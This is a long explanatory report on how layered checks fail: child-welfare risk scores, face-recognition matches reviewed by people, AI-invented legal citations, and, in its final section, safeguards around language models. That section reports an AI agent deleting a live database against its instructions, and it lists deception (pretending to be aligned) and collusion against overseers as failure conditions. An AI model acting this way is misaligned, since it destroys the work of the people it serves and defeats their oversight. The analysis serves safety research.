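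A longer study, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), did find that the tool helped. It examined 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 and estimated that the tool cut a racial gap of 10.9 points by 3.3 points. The reduction was largest among the highest-scoring reports, which are investigated by default. It lasted for those reports, but the overall gap partly returned. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool, but their study covers more years than the 2022 analyses and allows for changes in the kinds of reports the county received. A gap doesn't prove unfair treatment, since children in one group may be at greater risk, so the study also compared children with similar estimated chances of future maltreatment. It found that the gap narrowed but did not disappear.

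In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues watched nine caseworkers and four supervisors at work and interviewed them. One report scored 20 because of the family's long history with public services, but the caseworker wanted to dismiss it because the child was already in custody. Another scored only 11, but the caseworker recommended investigating because the report involved young children, alleged drug use, a recent truancy case and serious dental problems.

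Many of the staff thought the tool scored families too high if they had used public services a lot. The county's data doesn't show therapy that a family pays for privately. In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a worker says that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Black families have more contact with these services on average, so discounting old records can narrow the racial gap. A supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome", but five caseworkers said they deliberately considered racial bias in who gets reported. The interviews took place three years after the decisions in the data, when staff were using a newer version of the tool, so they offer a likely but unproven explanation.

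### Whether children were better off

The two analyses differ on whether staff using the tool were more accurate than the tool alone. In the original data, the tool's decisions were right for 51.0% of children and the staff's for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not tell which was more accurate, so it remains unproven that staff and the tool together are more accurate than either alone.

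The measure is also doubtful. It counts an investigation as right if the child was removed from home within two years or reported again within two months, and a dismissal as right if neither happened. But the decision itself affects both outcomes, because the county is less likely to remove a child from a family it never investigates. Staff were also asking whether the child was safe now, for example whether there was food in the fridge, rather than trying to predict removal.

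It is easier to show that staff did better with the tool than without it. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a miss when staff dismissed a report and a child in it entered foster care within six months. Misses fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports involving white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% of reports involving Black children. This before-and-after comparison had no control group for dismissed reports, so other changes in the county may explain part of the fall.

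Foster care is an imperfect sign of danger, too. One caseworker observed that the county's involvement raises the risk of removal, since only the county can remove a child. A "correct" score is what the model would have produced from accurate inputs, and the model was trained on the county's past decisions. Staff who agreed with correct scores may therefore have repeated the county's earlier mistakes.

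Injuries are a more direct measure of harm. In a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado (*Better Together?*, 2025, summarised by Rittenhouse and colleagues), Grimon and Mills found that fewer children went to hospital with injuries when staff could see a risk score. They also found smaller racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. This is better evidence that a score can help children, but the trial tested a different tool, and only 4% of the children involved were Black.

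Staff elsewhere may not respond as Allegheny's did. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored middling scores, noticed extreme ones and rarely changed a decision to match the score. Someone who seldom acts on a score is well protected from its errors but gains little from it. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) notes that research on such tools has produced conflicting results that are hard to apply to other places.

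### Criticism and the county's reply

Allegheny County still uses the tool, and its Department of Human Services describes it in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* as a support for professional judgement, not a replacement. Critics say the data reflect how closely the authorities watch poor and Black families as well as how children are treated. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research arguing that excessive surveillance of these families becomes embedded in the tool. The writer Virginia Eubanks, an early critic, feared that a county short of money might eventually let the tool decide alone.

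In 2018 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services replied that Eubanks's account contained numerous inaccuracies, and its leaders say they never let the tool make the decision. The county has also said that for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families had without benefits. It stopped using benefits data in November 2018. In its 2024 paper, the county argues that the tool has narrowed racial gaps and cites the study of the faulty scores as evidence that staff do not rely too much on the tool.

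The same paper also reports that some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing, and that they did not know which data it used. Their willingness to disagree protected families when the scores were wrong. The default to dismiss low-scoring reports was also added only after the fault had ended. If the tool overlooked a family's history today, it could recommend dismissing the report, and a hurried screener might accept that more readily than a low score alone.

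## Face recognition checked by people

Face-recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. Many organisations then have a person confirm the match, because a wrong one can put an innocent person in jail. Allegheny County's screeners could check a risk score against a family's records and the caller's account, but someone checking a face-recognition match often has only the photographs that the software has already compared. Their accuracy depends on whether they are comparing two photographs or looking through the results of a search.

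### A pair of photographs or a list of look-alikes

One-to-one matching means deciding whether two images show the same person, as when an official compares a traveller with a passport. People do this easily with faces they know but badly with strangers. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with the people in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. They were no more accurate than students.

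In a one-to-many search, the software compares a photograph of an unknown person with every face in a database and returns a candidate list of the most similar faces. A reviewer then decides whether any of them belongs to the person in the photograph, who may not be in the database.

The search makes the reviewer's task harder because it picks out the faces most likely to mislead. Suppose one stranger in 100,000 looks enough like the person in the photograph to fool a reviewer. Eight photographs picked at random would include such a look-alike about once in 12,500 attempts. But a database of a million people would contain about ten look-alikes, and a good search would put them at the top of the list. A reviewer's accuracy on random pairs of strangers is therefore a poor guide to the conditional miss rate, which here means how often the reviewer accepts a wrong face that the software has ranked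 highly.

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) measured how accurately people check such lists. The study used real Australian passport photographs and the software that the passport office used to look for people applying under a second name. Each list had eight faces from a database of more than a million, and half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant. Untrained participants were right on 47.6% of lists, and passport officers who checked such lists in their daily work were right on 48.1%. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50% but would have missed every fraud.

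In an earlier experiment with ten-face line-ups put together by researchers, people made errors on only about 30% of trials. Ageing explains part of the difference, since the adults' passport photographs were taken almost ten years apart on average. But ageing affected accuracy only on lists that included the applicant, and people did just as badly on lists that didn't. White and colleagues attribute the errors on those lists to how well the software finds look-alikes.

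Seven specialist examiners did much better, scoring 69.1%. They chose the wrong face less often but overlooked the right one as often as everyone else. Years in the job made no difference in either group of staff. Natural ability may matter more. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven "super-recognisers", people who are unusually good at recognising faces, scored 76% on the same kind of list, though they were not reliably better than the examiners.

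### One examiner and one algorithm

The best-known evidence for combining people with face recognition comes from the simpler task of comparing pairs of faces. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) asked 184 people to rate 20 difficult pairs on a seven-point scale, from certainly different to certainly the same. The professionals and super-recognisers had three months and could use their usual tools. Four algorithms rated the same pairs.

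The scores below are the probability that a randomly chosen pair of images of the same person gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen pair of images of different people. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. For people, the table gives the group's median score.

| Judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Best 2017 algorithm | 0.96 |
| Forensic examiners, who prepare evidence for court | 0.93 |
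| Reviewers, who make faster comparisons | 0.87 |
| Other 2017 algorithm | 0.85 |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| 2016 algorithm | 0.76 |
| Students | 0.68 |
| 2015 algorithm | 0.68 |

The researchers then converted each algorithm's similarity score to the seven-point scale and averaged it with one examiner's rating. With the best algorithm, the median accuracy score was a perfect 1, higher than for one examiner alone, the algorithm alone, or two examiners averaged together. Without an algorithm, it took four examiners to reach a median of 1. Adding the 2015 algorithm did not improve an examiner's accuracy.

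This was complementarity, but in a setting unlike most workplaces. The examiners never saw the algorithm's score, so it could not influence them, and the researchers did the averaging. NIST, the US standards agency that led the study, noted at the time that forensic laboratories did not combine judgements in this way. A perfect score is also easier to reach on a test of 20 pairs than over a career of casework.

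### What people can add to a better algorithm

Algorithms have since improved so much that on good photographs there may be no errors left for a person to correct. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) used a research system that judged all 160 of their pairs correctly. People got an average of 64% right in a pilot test. Averaging a person's judgments with those of a system that makes no errors cannot improve the result and can make it worse. Errors are more likely with poor images, and the stills that police take from security cameras are often poor.

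In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) worked out when averaging still helps. They combined the ratings of 73 people, from students to examiners, with those of an older algorithm that scored 0.947. The average beat both the person and the machine when their separate scores were close. People who scored up to about 0.09 below the machine could still improve the result, but most of those further behind made it worse. When the researchers combined everyone's ratings with the machine's regardless of ability, about a quarter of the combinations did worse than the machine alone. On the 20 pairs of faces from 2018, people could score up to about 0.19 below the machine and still help.

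Using the machine alone whenever a person fell outside that range raised the average score only slightly, from 0.962 to 0.969, but it raised the lowest score from 0.874 to 0.947, the machine's own score. The researchers chose and tested the cutoff on the same data, so it may work less well elsewhere. An employer would also have to test every reviewer, which the passport office in White and colleagues' study did not do when hiring.

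### When people see the verdict first

Most reviewers work in the advisory arrangement, seeing the machine's answer before giving their own. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) showed volunteers pairs of faces labelled "same" or "different" regardless of the truth. When the faces belonged to different people, volunteers judged them to be the same person 25% of the time if the label was "same" and 17% of the time if it was "different". The labels did not change how well volunteers could tell faces apart, but volunteers accepted a match on less resemblance when the label was "same" than when it was "different". It made no difference whether they thought the label came from a computer or a person, although more of them said they distrusted other people's identifications than a computer's.

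People also reject a machine's correct answers. In Hua, Hancock and Carragher's *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), 129 people judged 78 pairs of faces, then saw a system's verdict on each and could change their answers. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Seeing its verdicts raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have done much better by copying it. To score that low, they must have gone against at least one in seven of its correct verdicts. On the few pairs where the system was wrong, seeing its verdict cut their accuracy by 31% to 45%, depending on how long they had seen the faces.

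None of the people Mueller and colleagues tested matched the face recognition system's perfect score, although they knew it had been over 99.9% accurate on similar photographs. Those who saw only its verdict became more likely to call any pair a match. Those who also saw its similarity rating were more cautious when that rating was borderline. Pairs that looked more alike to people also tended to get higher similarity ratings from the system, with a correlation of about 0.5 for pairs showing the same person. If this holds for harder images, people and machines will often make mistakes on the same faces.

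*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* came closer to the situation behind wrongful arrests by simulating police searches. Participants saw a culprit's face and three candidates, none of whom was the culprit. Even so, 74% of participants identified one of them when each candidate came with a similarity score, and 57% did when each came with background information instead. A detective usually has both the score and the background information. In the experiment both were random, but participants thought a candidate looked more like the culprit if the score was high or if the person had supposedly committed similar crimes.

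### The arrest of Robert Williams

Robert Williams's lawsuit against the city of Detroit revealed how a false match passed each later check. In October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a shop in the city. A loss-prevention contractor reviewed the security video and sent it to the police.

The Michigan State Police first ran a dim still from the video against a database that included driving-licence photographs. An expired licence photograph of Williams came ninth on the list of candidates.

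An analyst then chose Williams from the list. Passport officers in White and colleagues' study were wrong about half the time on this task, and the analyst had a much worse image than a passport photograph. The report sent to Detroit carried a warning in capital letters that the match was only a lead and not probable cause, the level of evidence US police need for an arrest.

The detective should have looked for other evidence, such as where Williams had been that day. Instead, police put his licence photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to the contractor, who picked him. She had seen the thief only in the video the still came from.

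A line-up is useful when police suspect someone for reasons other than appearance, because an innocent suspect is then unlikely to be the one who looks most like the culprit. Williams was in the line-up only because he resembled the man in the video. The contractor would probably have picked him whether he was guilty or not, so her choice added almost no evidence beyond the face recognition match.

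A magistrate then signed the arrest warrant. According to the lawsuit, the police did not explain in their request that the witness had not been in the shop, or how poor the image was. The match and the identification both came from the same few seconds of video, although they appeared to be two separate pieces of evidence.

Police arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the still, he held it beside his face, and one detective conceded the computer must have got it wrong. Prosecutors dropped the case. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and to stop making arrests based only on a face-recognition match or on a line-up that directly follows one.

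The wrong match caused every later layer to fail, much as the wrong order did at UCSF. The hospital's robot and scanner could not check whether an order was right, but the analyst, the detective and the magistrate could all have asked for evidence that did not depend on the video.

### How many arrests are known

In a June 2026 report on a new lawsuit, *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, CBS News counted over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. This is a minimum because it includes only cases that became public. Calculating how often searches lead to wrongful arrests would also require knowing how many searches police make and how many wrongful arrests go undiscovered.

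More cases emerged that autumn. A Tennessee woman who had spent six months in jail sued over a match made in North Dakota, as McConvey reported in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026). Her complaint alleges that police used the match as probable cause without other evidence. In Jacksonville, Florida, police made several wrongful arrests after treating possible matches as grounds for arrest, according to McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026). One of the men arrested there, a 38-year-old father, lost $45,000 because of his case, as Payne reports in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026).

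In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who was arrested in 2024 on suspicion of passing a bad cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. His complaint says the police department's policy treated face recognition matches only as leads, so, as in Detroit, a written warning did not stop the arrest. The ruling allows his lawsuit to continue but does not decide it.

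### The European two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Nobody may act on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

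The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates. EU or national lawmakers can also drop the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A government could therefore exempt the police, even though their mistakes can put people in jail.

The rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but that summer the EU postponed the requirements for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Joinble's *EU Digital Omnibus* lists biometric identification among the systems affected. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). According to Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI*, systems already on the market by the new date will have to comply only if their design changes substantially afterwards.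 However, the 2024 act separately gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

### Would two people catch the errors?

Two people who judge separately are usually more accurate than one. In the 2018 experiment, averaging two reviewers' ratings raised median accuracy from 0.87 to 0.93, and averaging two super-recognisers' ratings raised it from 0.83 to 0.98. But the European rule gives each person a veto instead of averaging their ratings, so it should block more false matches and also more true ones.

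The experiment with "same" and "different" labels gives a rough idea of the size of both effects. When the label read "same", volunteers accepted 25% of the false matches and 72% of the true ones. If two such people judged independently, both would accept 6% of the false matches and 52% of the true ones. But some faces are harder than others, so two people would tend to make the same mistakes. If half of the false matches fooled half of all viewers and the rest fooled nobody, two people would both accept 12.5% of them. That is twice as many as if they erred independently, but half as many as one person would accept.

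Hiding the label would help as well. Volunteers who saw no label accepted 19% of false matches and 70% of true ones. If two of them judged each pair independently, both would accept about 4% of false matches and 49% of true ones. The volunteers were untrained and the pairs were difficult, so the exact figures would not carry over to police work. Still, showing reviewers the label seems to add false matches and gain few true ones.

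The act does not require this separation. The reviewers' task is to confirm an identification the system has already made, so both may start from its answer. Under the preamble, the person operating the system can be one of the two, and it could be enough for the system's logs to record their separate verifications. The experiment suggests that seeing the first reviewer's agreement would sway the second about as much as a computer's verdict would.

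Choosing the right people may matter as much as having two of them. Phillips and colleagues' 2025 study also paired people at random. On the 20 pairs of faces from 2018, they scored an average of 0.874, compared with 0.796 for individuals and 0.958 for the algorithm alone. The best possible pairing of people raised the average to 0.961. Passport officers who do no better than students could satisfy a rule that requires training but not a test of accuracy. White and colleagues suggest choosing staff by their scores on realistic tests, and slipping known matches into their daily work to see how many they find.

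Two people can also agree and be wrong. After a series of US bank robberies in 2014, police arrested Steve Talley, whose estranged former wife had identified him in security footage. An FBI face examiner later supported her identification, but Talley was not the robber. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) reports that he spent almost two months in maximum-security detention.

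Article 26(10) of the AI Act deals with this more directly. When police use these systems to search recorded images, it forbids any decision that harms a person legally if the decision rests solely on the system's output. Like the Kentucky ruling, this pushes police to find another kind of evidence. Osorio cleared himself by showing that he was somewhere else, which nobody could have learned by comparing the photographs again.

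## AI-invented citations in court filings

AI tools can produce a plausible case name, volume number, page and quotation for a case that doesn't exist, or attach an invented quotation to a real case. Lawyers and judges call these inventions hallucinations. Citations are much easier to check than face-recognition matches, for which the checker may have only photographs. Lawyers can usually open the court decision online within minutes, but many don't.

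Several people could stop an invented citation before it affects a ruling. The lawyer drafting the document can look up every cited case, and so can colleagues or a second firm working for the same client. Many firms have written rules requiring this. Once the document is filed, the opposing lawyers read it for weaknesses, and the judge and law clerks read it before ruling. People who represent themselves have only the opponent and the court to catch their mistakes.

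### Two firms and an unchecked outline

In Lacey v. State Farm, a woman accused an insurance company of handling a claim in bad faith. The court appointed Michael Wilner, a retired judge, as special master to decide which documents the insurer could keep confidential. Her law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, filed a ten-page brief on that question in April 2025. Wilner's sanctions order, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), includes sworn statements in which three of the lawyers describe what each had assumed about the others.

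A partner at Ellis George prepared an outline using three AI tools, two of them made for lawyers, and sent it to K&L Gates without mentioning the AI. An associate there wrote the brief. He checked the cases he had found himself but not those in the outline, because he believed Ellis George had already checked them. A K&L Gates partner made general comments and presumed that Ellis George, which had agreed to finalise and file the brief, would check every citation. The Ellis George partner assumed that the lawyers drafting the brief would do it, so nobody checked every citation.

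This resembles the shirking that Sagan feared among guards, although these lawyers had some reason to trust each other. The associate used to work at Ellis George and knew its standards. K&L Gates also blocked its lawyers from using AI tools without special training, but that could not stop them from receiving AI research emailed by a colleague.

Wilner received the brief at about noon on 14 April and looked up several of the cases because he found them persuasive. One quotation did not appear in the decision cited for it, and he could not find another case, Booth v. Allstate. He emailed the lawyers at about 4 p.m. Two hours later they filed a revised brief that replaced both citations but still contained about six AI errors, including another case that did not exist. The K&L Gates partner had thought that probably only the two citations Wilner mentioned were wrong. The lawyers checked the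 whole brief only after Wilner demanded a sworn explanation. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong.

The replacements also had problems. The new quotation was real, but the brief gave the wrong page for it. The lawyers replaced Booth with an Arizona decision, which they cited to support a sentence about California courts.

All three lawyers later swore that they had personally checked every citation. Their lists of corrections are nearly identical, and all three put the replacement quotation on page 477, but Wilner had found it on page 483. The Ellis George partner said he had compared his findings with his colleagues'. The three checks were therefore probably not independent, and the lawyers may have copied a mistake from one list to another.

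Wilner refused to consider the brief, denied the request for documents and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He wrote that he had almost included the invented material in a judicial order.

### A large firm with written rules

Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York firm that advises OpenAI, had the kind of policy that might have helped in Lacey. Its lawyers must complete two training modules before using generative AI. The firm trains them to "trust nothing and verify everything" and requires them, in its office manual, to check every citation an AI tool gives them. It also has a separate procedure for reviewing citations.

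Sullivan & Cromwell's AI policy and citation review both failed on an emergency motion that the firm filed in a New York bankruptcy court on 9 April 2026. In a letter to the judge, the firm admitted that its lawyers had not followed the policy and that the review had missed the errors (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found them. The Sullivan & Cromwell partner in charge learned of the problem a week after the filing and told the court two days later.

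According to Legal Cheek, Boies Schiller reported that Sullivan & Cromwell's motion misquoted the bankruptcy code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) counts roughly 40 corrections to the motion and related documents. The corrected errors include wrong volume numbers and quotations that do not appear in the cases.

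Sullivan & Cromwell thought that manual mistakes had caused or contributed to some of the errors in the motion. When the firm rechecked its other filings in the case, it found more errors that it did not attribute to AI, including a citation that confused a section of the bankruptcy code with a procedural rule. If those filings went through the usual citation review, the review was missing ordinary mistakes as well as AI errors.

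The motion also included requests for some orders without advance notice to the other side. A judge may have to rule on such a request before any opponent has read it, in which case the opponent's review, which caught these errors, would come too late.

Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware federal case in which the court itself found invented authorities in a brief. One of the three lawyers responsible said he had received the brief at the last minute, which left little time to check it. In a state case described by Delaware Courts (2026), a lawyer used AI to revise the text of a brief and did not verify the citations before filing. The opponents challenged them in their reply. Revising with AI can introduce errors into citations that someone has already checked, so they have to be checked after the last revision.

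### Errors in judges' own orders

Invented material can also come from a judge's staff. On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey issued an opinion containing quotations that did not exist. An intern had used ChatGPT for research, which the judge had banned verbally but not in writing. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued an emergency order that a law clerk had drafted with the AI tool Perplexity. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025) reports that the order referred to parties and allegations unconnected to the case. Both judges withdrew their rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out the errors.

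Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) each wrote to the federal courts' administrative office that every draft normally goes through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but that an early draft had gone out without them. The letters are dated a day apart and use nearly the same words. If the explanation is right, the errors got through because nobody carried out the reviews, rather than because the reviews missed them.

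| Document | Who caught the errors | How long after filing or issue |
|---|---|---|
| Lacey brief | Special master, then the lawyers on his orders | About four hours for the first two, four days for the rest |
| Sullivan & Cromwell motion | Opposing lawyers | About a week |
| Neals's opinion | Defence lawyers | 22 days |
| Wingate's order | Defence lawyers | Three days or less |

In each case, someone outside the team that wrote the document noticed the invented citations first. Colleagues may catch them more often than these cases suggest, because a lawyer who finds one before filing deletes it and nobody else hears about it.

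### Why the number of known cases is not a miss rate

The best-known record of these errors is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It listed 1,455 cases worldwide in May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. A separate British list by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

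Charlotin's database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, along with some in which the court did not confirm the use of AI. To calculate a miss rate, we would also need to know how many filings contained invented citations that nobody noticed. Suppose courts identified 900 filings with invented citations. The database would gain 900 entries whether there were 1,000 such filings or 9,000, but the miss rate would be 10% in the first case and 90% in the second.

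The database also cannot show how well each layer works. It omits errors that colleagues caught before filing, and it has no separate field for who discovered each error or how many people had missed it.

Vaquill counted 14 American cases involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. The increase could reflect more lawyers using AI, or judges and opponents checking more carefully. Another 885 American cases involved people representing themselves, which is more than the number involving lawyers. But without knowing how many people in each group use AI, we can't tell which group is more prone to these errors.

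### Looking up a citation and reading the case

Rereading a brief is a poor way to find invented citations because they look like real ones, and a second reader sees the same plausible name and number as the first. Looking up the citation in a legal database brings in evidence from outside the brief. If the case does not exist, the search will normally not find it.

Finding a cited case in a search shows only that the case exists. The Ellis George partner listed ten citations that needed correcting. Two were to cases that did not exist, and a simple search would have caught those. The other eight were to real cases, but two had the wrong page number and six had quotation marks around words that were not a quotation. Someone had to open the decisions and compare the text to find those errors.

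Catching a real case that a lawyer has misdescribed takes more work than catching an invented one, because someone has to read enough of the decision to judge whether it supports the argument. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law those cases supposedly supported, which the court called a cover-up.

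The search also has to use a source other than the tool that produced the citation. In Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 New York case, opponents and the court questioned at least six invented decisions. The lawyers who had cited them then filed what they said were copies of the opinions, but ChatGPT had written those too. Tools made for lawyers are not a safe substitute for opening the case. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

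### Invented references that pass peer review

Some scientific papers also cite papers that do not exist, and preLights' *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) highlights a large study of the problem. In January 2026 the AI-detection company GPTZero reported about 100 invented references in some 50 papers accepted for the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each paper had typically passed at least three reviewers.

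Three peer reviewers add little protection if none of them looks up references. Reviewers mainly judge whether the methods and results are sound, and one wrong entry in a long bibliography seldom affects that. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of looking up any particular reference, an invented one has about an 86% chance of getting past all three, even if they choose independently. Opposing lawyers have more reason to check, because exposing an invented case can help them win.

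GPTZero searched about 4,800 accepted papers and confirmed invented references in roughly 1% of them. This is closer to a proper measurement than Charlotin's database, because GPTZero did not rely on complaints. But it doesn't show how often reviewers miss invented references, because it leaves out papers that they rejected or had corrected. GPTZero also sells software for finding such errors, so it has an interest in publicising them.

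### Penalties, rules and printed cases

Courts have responded mainly by punishing lawyers after the event. Among American cases in which a court ordered lawyers to pay, Vaquill found that the median payment was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. In June 2026, a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. Several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyers had admitted the problem promptly. This gives lawyers a reason to recheck the whole document when someone reports one bad citation, though not all do. Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*, describes a June 2026 case in which lawyers for an American campaign group filed a corrected brief containing more fake cases.

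Known cases have continued to rise despite the penalties. There might have been even more without them, but nobody has shown that the penalties work.

Other courts have added rules. Florida's courts now require each filing to include a verification that the authorities it cites exist and that the citations are accurate. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI and decided against it. Lawyers in federal court already certify, by signing a document, that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. Another certificate may remind them to check, but they can sign it without looking up the cases they cite.

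The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts recommends that judges and their staff independently verify everything an AI tool produces. Neals has put in writing his ban on using AI for research and drafting, and has strengthened the review of opinions. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review each draft independently, and his staff print every cited case and attach it to the final draft. Attaching the cases looks the most promising of these measures, because a missing case is easy to notice and the reader has the evidence at hand. Someone still has to read the attached cases, and Wingate has published no results.

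Courts could test any of these measures by checking a random sample of filings before and after introducing it. They could identify the worst documents without checking every citation. If nine of 27 citations are wrong, as in Lacey, opening five at random and comparing them with the brief has an 89% chance of exposing at least one error. Confirming only that the five cases exist has a 34% chance of exposing at least one of the two invented cases. Any error would be a reason to check the rest of the document.

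## AI systems checked by other AI systems and by people

Nobody can look up whether a language model will behave safely with every user and every task, the way they can look up whether a court case exists. No safeguard that developers have built guarantees it either, so they combine several imperfect ones. Some of these safeguards are AI systems too, so they may fail in the same situations as the model they check.

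### The layers around a language model

The earliest layer is the choice of training data. Developers can leave out text that would teach a model dangerous skills, such as some virus research. Safety training then steers the model towards answers that people rate as helpful and harmless, and gives it practice in refusing harmful requests. Once the model is in use, filters screen what users ask and what it answers. Monitoring software checks for signs of misuse, or checks the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. Developers can also limit what an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, can change in the outside world. For important decisions, a person may have to approve the result.

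The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, calls this layering defence in depth and illustrates it with slices of Swiss cheese. It describes the layers as "independent", which is an aim rather than a finding. It also gives a weakness for nearly every safeguard it lists. People who rate answers sometimes reward flattery, filters are vulnerable to some attacks, and human overseers are slow and prone to automation bias. According to developers' own figures, attacks on new models still often succeed, though less often than they used to.

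Developers have nevertheless adopted layered safeguards. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that they combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites a statement by OpenAI that lists defence in depth among its core safety principles, and a Google DeepMind paper that applies it to misuse.

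Some apparent layers add little protection. In one incident, an AI agent deleted a company's live database although its instructions clearly told it not to change anything. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this kind of rule "Pretty Please" enforcement, because only the model enforces it, so if the model goes wrong, the rule fails too. Ordinary access control would have been a separate layer, since a database can refuse a deletion from an account without permission, whatever the model does.

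### Seven techniques and seven conditions for failure

Dung and Mai asked which alignment techniques, or methods of making an AI system behave as people intend, would fail under the same conditions. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the ten always fail together, the risk is 10%, which is worse than using a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

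Even a small overlap in weaknesses removes most of the benefit. Suppose each of ten techniques fails 10% of the time overall. If there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten, and they otherwise fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is about 1%. That is a hundred million times higher than if their failures were fully independent. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared condition, so an eleventh technique with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

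Dung and Mai considered seven conditions that might defeat many techniques:

- Cost: the technique is so expensive, or weakens the AI so much, that developers don't use it.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models learn early in their development to pretend to be aligned.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check each other cooperate against their overseers.
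- Emergent misalignment: extra training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour in unrelated areas.
- Judging: it is not much easier to judge a piece of work than to produce it.
- Generalisation: a model behaves well in training but not in new situations.

They then judged seven techniques against these conditions:

| Technique | Method | Conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | All except cost and collusion |
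| AI feedback | An AI rates answers against written principles | All except cost |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | All except cost |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | All except deception; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter activity inside the model linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
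| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the results | Cost, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |

The three cheapest forms of training, which use human feedback, AI feedback or a weaker supervisor, share five of the seven failure conditions. Dung and Mai say this is because all three adjust a model that has already acquired most of its abilities from a huge body of text. Combining them would therefore add less protection than the number of layers suggests.

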